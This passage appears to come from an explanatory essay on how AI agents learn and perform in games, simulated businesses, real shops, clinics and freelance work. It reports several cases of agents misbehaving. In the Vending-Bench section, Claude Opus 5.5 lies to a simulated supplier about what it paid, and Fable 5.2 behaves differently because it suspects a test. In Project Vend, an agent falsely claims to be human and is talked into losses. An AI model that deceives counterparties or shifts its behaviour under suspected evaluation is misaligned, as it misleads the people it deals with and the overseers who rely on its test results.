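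Many smaller models still do badly. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%. ARC Prize lists no score for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which would be the most useful comparison because it has never learned from images.

### How GPT-6 Astra learned the games

Astra kept short notes in a notation it made up for each game. One entry recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction the player was facing, and the fact that they were carrying nothing. Another listed three changes to make in order, starting with "extend8 to3", where 8 was the color of a part that could change length. The notes described the situation and the rules compactly enough for Astra to plan several moves ahead. Claude Opus 5 had already translated some games into algebra in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

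In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it started with a program that found routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Astra was looking ahead with a world model that it built and corrected as it played, so it avoided the café manager's problem of reasoning carefully from the wrong numbers.

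Some weaker models could do nearly as well when researchers made them work this way. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema, in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against everything it has seen, and plans with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13% in the standard harness. The 95% is somewhat inflated, because when a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result.

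### What a player needs to remember

In July OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly and found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only its earlier moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 40 grids at most. Some of GPT-5.5's failure to commit to an idea may therefore have been due to this lost context.

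OpenAI then kept the model's reasoning and had the model summarize old material instead of losing it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. A café's ordering system could have the same problem if it kept its orders and sales but not the reasons for its orders. Its records might show that it once ordered 60 loaves and sold 38, but not that the order was a test of whether a street festival brings in customers.

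Memory also raised Astra's score more than thinking longer before each move did. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at the highest effort setting. In the harness that preserved its reasoning, it scored 96.7% even with effort set to "none". If that setting really produces no private reasoning, the harness had little to preserve, and most of the gain must have come from keeping a better summary of the game so far.

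The choice of harness complicates comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not harnesses built with knowledge of the test.

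People remember why they made their last move, so a harness that lets a model do the same makes the comparison with people fairer. A harness with built-in strategies partly tests its designer's skill, and may not work in other environments. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another.

### Whether reading or practice taught the models to explore

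These results fit two explanations. Training on enough text may make a model able to investigate, so that it needs only the chance to act and a good record of what it did. Or developers may have trained it to investigate through reinforcement learning.

Two facts favor learning from text. The models' weights don't change during a game, and better memory alone tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. By the end of a game, the model can apply rules it couldn't apply at the start, though Sutton doesn't count this as learning. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives an example with a much more modest system, an open model running on a single graphics card. The system tested ideas in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs. It scored 75.56% on a competition's public leaderboard without any training on the test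 games.

But all these models had already gone through reinforcement learning, and one of the submissions Frieder selected for ARC-AGI-3 switched after six hours to weights that had received more of this training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's abilities to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, as of March 2026, models without reasoning at test time still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1, a much easier set of puzzles that only require inferring a pattern from examples.

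Developers may also have trained models on similar games. ARC Prize thinks this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. In one of them, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the right colors for the numbers in a grid, although nobody had told it which color each number stood for. The private ARC-AGI-3 games differ more from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation less useful but doesn't rule it out.

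Reinforcement learning therefore probably explains much of the models' skill at exploring. Measuring its share would require testing one model before and after its reinforcement learning, with the same games and the same memory. Reinforcement learning without much prior knowledge has done less well. The winner of a 2025 preview competition, a small network that learned which actions changed the picture, scored 12.58% on three hidden games, largely by trying as many actions as it could. Astra needed about half as many actions as people, which fits the middle position that earlier training helps a model learn more from each new experience.

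ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence, because the games are "deterministic, closed-ended" and much simpler than the real world. Closed-ended means every game has a fixed goal to discover. Deterministic means the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player can settle a question with one well-chosen move. A café owner can't be as sure after one day of selling a new pastry, since it might sell out because it is good or because a coach party came in.

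### Learning from results that depend on luck

The simplest problem with this kind of uncertainty is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A player faces several machines (arms) with unknown chances of paying out. On each turn, the player chooses one machine and sees only what that one pays. Trying a machine the player knows little about provides information, but it usually pays less on that turn than playing the best machine so far.

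Suppose a café has room for one extra pastry a day and five to choose from. The best would sell out on 60% of days and each of the others on 40%. The owner tries each once, then always offers the one with the best record. If the best pastry fails on its first day and at least one other sells out, the owner will never offer the best one again, because its record stays at zero while the other's stays above zero. The chance of this is

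0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ 35%

The bonus that tree search gives to rarely tried actions prevents this. Suppose only one pastry sells out on its first day, and it then fails twice. With w = 1, its value is 1/3 + √(ln 7 / 3), or about 1.14. Each pastry that has failed once has a value of 0 + √(ln 7 / 1), or about 1.39, so the owner tries one of those next.

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 problems like this, including one with the same five probabilities. The models read a description of the choices and their past results, then chose again. They often dropped the best option early and never returned to it, or kept choosing all the options about equally often. Only GPT-4 performed satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and a program gave it a summary of how often it had tried each option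 and the average result. That summary is easy to write for a bandit, but in a real café nobody may know in advance which facts to keep.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that Google's small Gemma 2 models left up to 55% of the options untried. When the researchers asked a model to work through a standard exploration rule that uses a bonus like the one above, its reasoning was correct 87% of the time. Yet even after correct reasoning, it chose the option with the best record so far 58% of the time and the option the rule recommended only 21% of the time. Reinforcement learning made the models explore more, though still not enough. Making them try every option first helped a lot, which suggests that their main weakness was gathering information rather than using it.

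Those models were much weaker than the leading ones of 2026 and lacked today's training for long reasoning. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, but now finds that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The gap between understanding a game and playing it well therefore seems to have mostly closed in deterministic games. Models are still weak at exploring larger problems, such as the simulated greenhouses and data centers that Chen and colleagues asked agents to repair.

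In a simple bandit problem, such as learning which pastry a café should offer, a model that can run code can write a standard bandit algorithm as a short program and follow its picks, rather than judging for itself when to try other options. The café's owner still has to decide which pastries to include and whether selling out is the right measure of success, since a pastry can sell out every day just because the café bakes only three.

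## Results in simulation and in real shops, clinics and jobs

Few owners would let a model run their café just to test it, so developers usually test models on simulated businesses first. A model may do better or worse in simulation than in a real shop, a difference engineers call the sim-to-real gap. For robots the gap comes mostly from physics, but for models managing people and money it comes from how the simulator handles demand, accidents, records and customers.

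### What a simulated business leaves out

Simulators usually calculate demand from a formula. Suppose a simulated shop sells an average of 25 − 7.5p cans of a drink a day, where p is the price in dollars. An agent running the shop will sell about 10 cans a day at $2 and about 2.5 at $3, and can work out the sales at every other price from those two results. If each can costs the shop $1, the most profitable price is about $2.17, and it won't change unless the formula does. Real customers get bored, find cheaper shops and tell their friends, so sales figures go out of date.

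Simulators also tend to leave out rare events. If a shop's freezer breaks down once every two years and ruins $4,000 of stock, a simulator without breakdowns overstates the average year's profit by $2,000. In that simulator, an agent that keeps everything in one freezer also scores higher than one that pays for a second. A simulator's stock records are accurate too, whereas in a real shop someone has to count the boxes and may miscount.

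Customers are even harder to simulate. Developers often have a language model play the customer, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests to an airline and an online shop. The agent always ran on GPT-5.2, and either one of 31 language models or one of 451 people played the customer.

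The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, completing up to 77.8%. A simulated customer often gave a name, email address and order number straight away, where a person might just ask for help with a return. Simulated customers also rarely got angry. GPT-4o's messages differed from people's in several ways:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
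|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. DeepSeek-V3.1, a text model, matched people most closely, scoring 76.0 out of 100 for similarity, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared them with each other. Giving GPT-5-mini instructions based on these findings made some of its behavior more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

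The test's automatic marking is another weak point. It checks whether the company's database ends up in exactly the expected state. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations the program marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those it marked as successes.

Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks of evenly spaced difficulty, so that an agent running on GPT-4o completed half of them on average with simulated customers. With people in the United States it completed 45.2% overall, but it completed 31% of attempts at the tasks it had always failed in simulation and only 39% at those it had completed 60% of the time. Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks was probably chance, since they had picked those tasks because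 the agent failed them five times in a row. That doesn't explain the drop on the 60% tasks, though there were only three tasks at each level of difficulty.

The agent also did worse with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with White speakers of standard American English (50.6%), a gap that a test with a single simulated customer would not have shown.

### A year with a simulated vending machine

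The best-known simulated business is *Vending-Bench 2*, made by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It searches the web for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Sales depend on factors such as price, weather, season and day of the week. Suppliers may overcharge, substitute other goods or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. But deliveries enter the inventory automatically.

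These are some of the results up to mid-November 2026:

| Model | Developer | Average balance after one simulated year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

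The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs. The other figures come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The models had tools for taking notes and setting reminders, and the leading ones' training included images and reinforcement learning as well as text, so their profits don't show what a model could earn from text training alone.

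Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, nearly four times the best model's result. This figure is not an average of people's actual results, so it doesn't show how an ordinary shopkeeper would compare with the models.

Fable 5.2 came only 12th, possibly in part because it had information about the test. It repeated the benchmark paper's description of each product as having a reference price, base sales and a fixed sensitivity to price. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and customers' complaints as possible test questions. It also ordered too little to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to caution. A model that treats a test as a possible simulation may behave better or worse in a real shop.

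Simulated suppliers are also easy to fool. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier it was paying $1.00 for a soda that actually cost it $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. A real wholesaler might ask for an invoice, or find out later and stop dealing with the shop. GPT-6 Astra came second without lying, so a high score didn't require it.

### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs had already tried something similar with a real fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the experiment's two phases. In the first, the fridge was run by an agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Claudius lost money. It gave discounts indiscriminately, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss.

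In the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and check suppliers' prices in a web browser. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was a rule requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product.

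Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. A second opinion from the same model removes few errors because it tends to repeat them.

It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the better model, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions over the same period, and employees got tired of pestering Claudius for deals. They could still fool it, as when one claimed without evidence that a department had voted on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had been elected to the job. Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated another of these machines into giving away its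 entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Some failures involved published facts. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions to be delivered months later, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The law is a favorite piece of trivia among economists and was very probably covered in the models' training data, but neither agent took it into account.

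Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice. That training comes after a model has learned from text. Claudius's generosity is therefore weaker evidence against text-only learning than failures by models with training beyond text usually are, because the later training may have caused it. Andon Labs wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its agents also struggled with long-term planning and general judgement, and that none had made a meaningful profit despite regular human help.

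### Andon Market and the Stockholm café

In 2026 Andon Labs moved to full-size shops. At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay. The news site SFGate visited in September and, according to Slashdot's summary, found a store with no customers that was losing money fast.

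Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened on 18 April 2026. The company signed the lease, gave an agent called Mona a budget of about $21,000 and told it to run a profitable café. Mona runs on Google's Gemini, specifically Gemini 3.1 Pro according to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*. Human baristas make the coffee and get their instructions through a messaging app.

Mona handled much of the setup competently. It turned the lease into a list of tasks, arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers, and interviewed and hired two baristas. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona also sold one customer 300 free-coffee vouchers for $952 and charged a start-up $317 to name a pastry after it for three months.

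Within about a month, the café had taken $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, though Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* notes that much of the money went on one-time setup costs. Mona's daily ordering is better evidence of poor management than the shrinking budget. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on some days Mona bought too much bread, and on others it missed the order deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times in the first two weeks and paid for expensive emergency deliveries. It also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 in delivery fees.

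Other purchases included 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh tomatoes. The baristas put the oddest items on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

By November the café still wasn't making a profit. Most days brought fewer than 10 purchases, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) had reported 50 to 80 customers a day in the first two weeks. A demand formula based on those weeks would have greatly overestimated demand by the autumn.

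### Why the shops struggled

These failures had different causes, and a better model would fix only some of them:

| Problem | Example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Reordering supplies after forgetting earlier orders | A permanent list of orders and stock |
| Missing local facts | Buying eggs for a kitchen without a stove | A list of equipment, or a question to the baristas |
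| Judgement | Replacing fresh tomatoes with canned ones | A better model, or a barista's approval |
| Manipulation | Believing an employee's claim about a vote | Rules that the agent can't waive |
| Too few customers | Fewer than 10 purchases on most days | A busier street, or a different business |

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributes the strange purchases to memory, because old orders drop out of Mona's context window. Something similar happened when a harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between moves in ARC-AGI-3. Lost memory would explain a second order of gloves, but not why Mona first ordered thousands for a café with a handful of staff. Andon Labs could test this by giving the same model a complete list of past orders and current stock, then asking it what to buy. If it still ordered 3,000 gloves, memory wouldn't be the problem.

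The egg mistake involved both a missing fact and poor judgement. Mona may not have known that the kitchen had no stove, though it could have asked. When the baristas told it, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. High-speed ovens generally use microwaves, and plenty of people have written about what microwaves do to eggs in their shells. Mona could have worked this out without a body, by connecting something it had probably read with the baristas' oven.

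The lack of customers is weaker evidence about Mona's judgement, because Andon Labs signed the lease before handing over the café, which is in a quiet neighborhood of a city with plenty of good coffee. Some early visitors presumably came for the novelty. A good human manager might have kept more of them, or might have lost money too.

Nobody ran a matching café with a human manager, so we can't tell whether a human would have earned more. Even a comparison with one such café would be too small. Suppose yearly profits at similar cafés have a standard deviation of $20,000 for reasons unrelated to the manager, and human managers earn $10,000 more than AI ones on average. It would take about 32 cafés in each group for that difference to reach twice its standard error. Individual mistakes, such as buying food nobody can cook, are more informative than the profit.

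Experiments like this also take up other people's time. Mona sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own mistakes. It also sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen, as part of an application for an outdoor seating permit, and they returned it for revision. The programmer Willison (2026) objects that these people hadn't agreed to take part, and thinks a person should check any action that affects outsiders. Such checks would slow the collection of real-world experience, which is one reason developers will keep using simulators despite their faults.

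### Diagnosing cases and helping patients

Unlike the shop tests, medical tests compare AI systems with human experts on the same cases. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

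These large gaps are good evidence that AI can beat generalists at choosing questions and interpreting the answers. But the simulated patient is unusually helpful. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, in which a language model held the case file and released each finding when the doctor or the AI asked for it. If the file had no result for a requested test, the model made up a plausible one. Someone had also examined the real patient, read the scans and put the findings into words beforehand, so the test skips much of the perception that Polanyi's argument is about.

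The 2025 version of MAI-DxO coordinated general models such as OpenAI's o3, which had learned from images and through reinforcement learning, so it isn't a test of text-only learning either.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues studied what happens when ordinary people have to supply the information. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home.

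| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models working alone from the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than those without one. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of its conversations, so much of the failure came after the model had given useful information, when participants had to decide which of its suggestions to believe. Participants also often left out important details when they described the problem.

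Bean and colleagues then had language models play the participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition about 60% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. A developer who had tested a chatbot only with simulated patients would have expected it to help real people much more than it did. All three chatbots are from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The real participants were also acting out a scenario, so people with real symptoms might describe them better, or might be too worried to describe them well.

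Studies in real clinics have mostly tested AI as an adviser to clinicians rather than as a replacement for them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) followed 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a GPT-4o system that checked their notes and warned of possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the system. Patients' reports of whether they felt better didn't differ significantly between the two groups. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) cites two more recent studies of decision support, one in an emergency department and the other a randomized trial in primary care.

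These designs suit hospitals, but they can't show whether AI could manage without the clinician. The clinician examines the patient and can ignore bad advice, but doesn't always do so. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians judged skin conditions with a model's help, and the researchers didn't tell them that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall but also led them to trust it when they shouldn't have.

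### Real projects for paying clients

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to ordinary office work. It tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had already completed for money, such as animations, architectural plans and data analysis. The agent gets the original brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

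That is a large improvement in 13 months, measured against work a professional delivered. But the agents use software tools and run on models trained with images and reinforcement learning, so the result is weak evidence about what text alone can teach. The index also leaves out work that involves a lot of contact with the client, such as tutoring. In the projects it includes, the client writes the brief beforehand and is then unavailable, so an agent can't find out halfway through that the client wanted something else.

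A model that beats another on one realistic test can lose to it on a different one. Fable 5.2 did about twice as well as GPT-6 Astra on freelance projects but made much less money from the simulated vending machine. A high score also doesn't mean a model can replace an employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the organization's standard for employees.

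### What improves with the model and what doesn't

The gap is closing fastest where the agent gets everything it needs at the start and produces something others can check, as in freelance projects. Long-term management is improving too. Grok 4.3 lost most of its $500 in Vending-Bench 2, while Grok 4.7 made about $10,000. Memory depends heavily on the harness, and developers can often fix lapses with a stock list or better notes. Resistance to manipulation is harder to measure, because people stop trying old tricks and invent new ones.

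Better models will also make fewer mistakes like the canned tomatoes, which a careful reader of cookbooks would avoid. A good model should predict that some customers will stop coming once the novelty has worn off, but it can't work out from general knowledge how many will stop in one part of Stockholm. For that, it needs the café's own recent sales figures.

An owner can collect this evidence before putting an agent in charge. Each morning for a month, the manager and the agent could separately write down a bread order. The owner would place the manager's order, record how many customers wanted bread, including those who came after it ran out, and calculate what each order would have earned. This gives the agent local experience and compares it with a person in the same café on the same days. This test wouldn't work for prices or discounts, because the owner wouldn't see how customers responded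 to the agent's choice.
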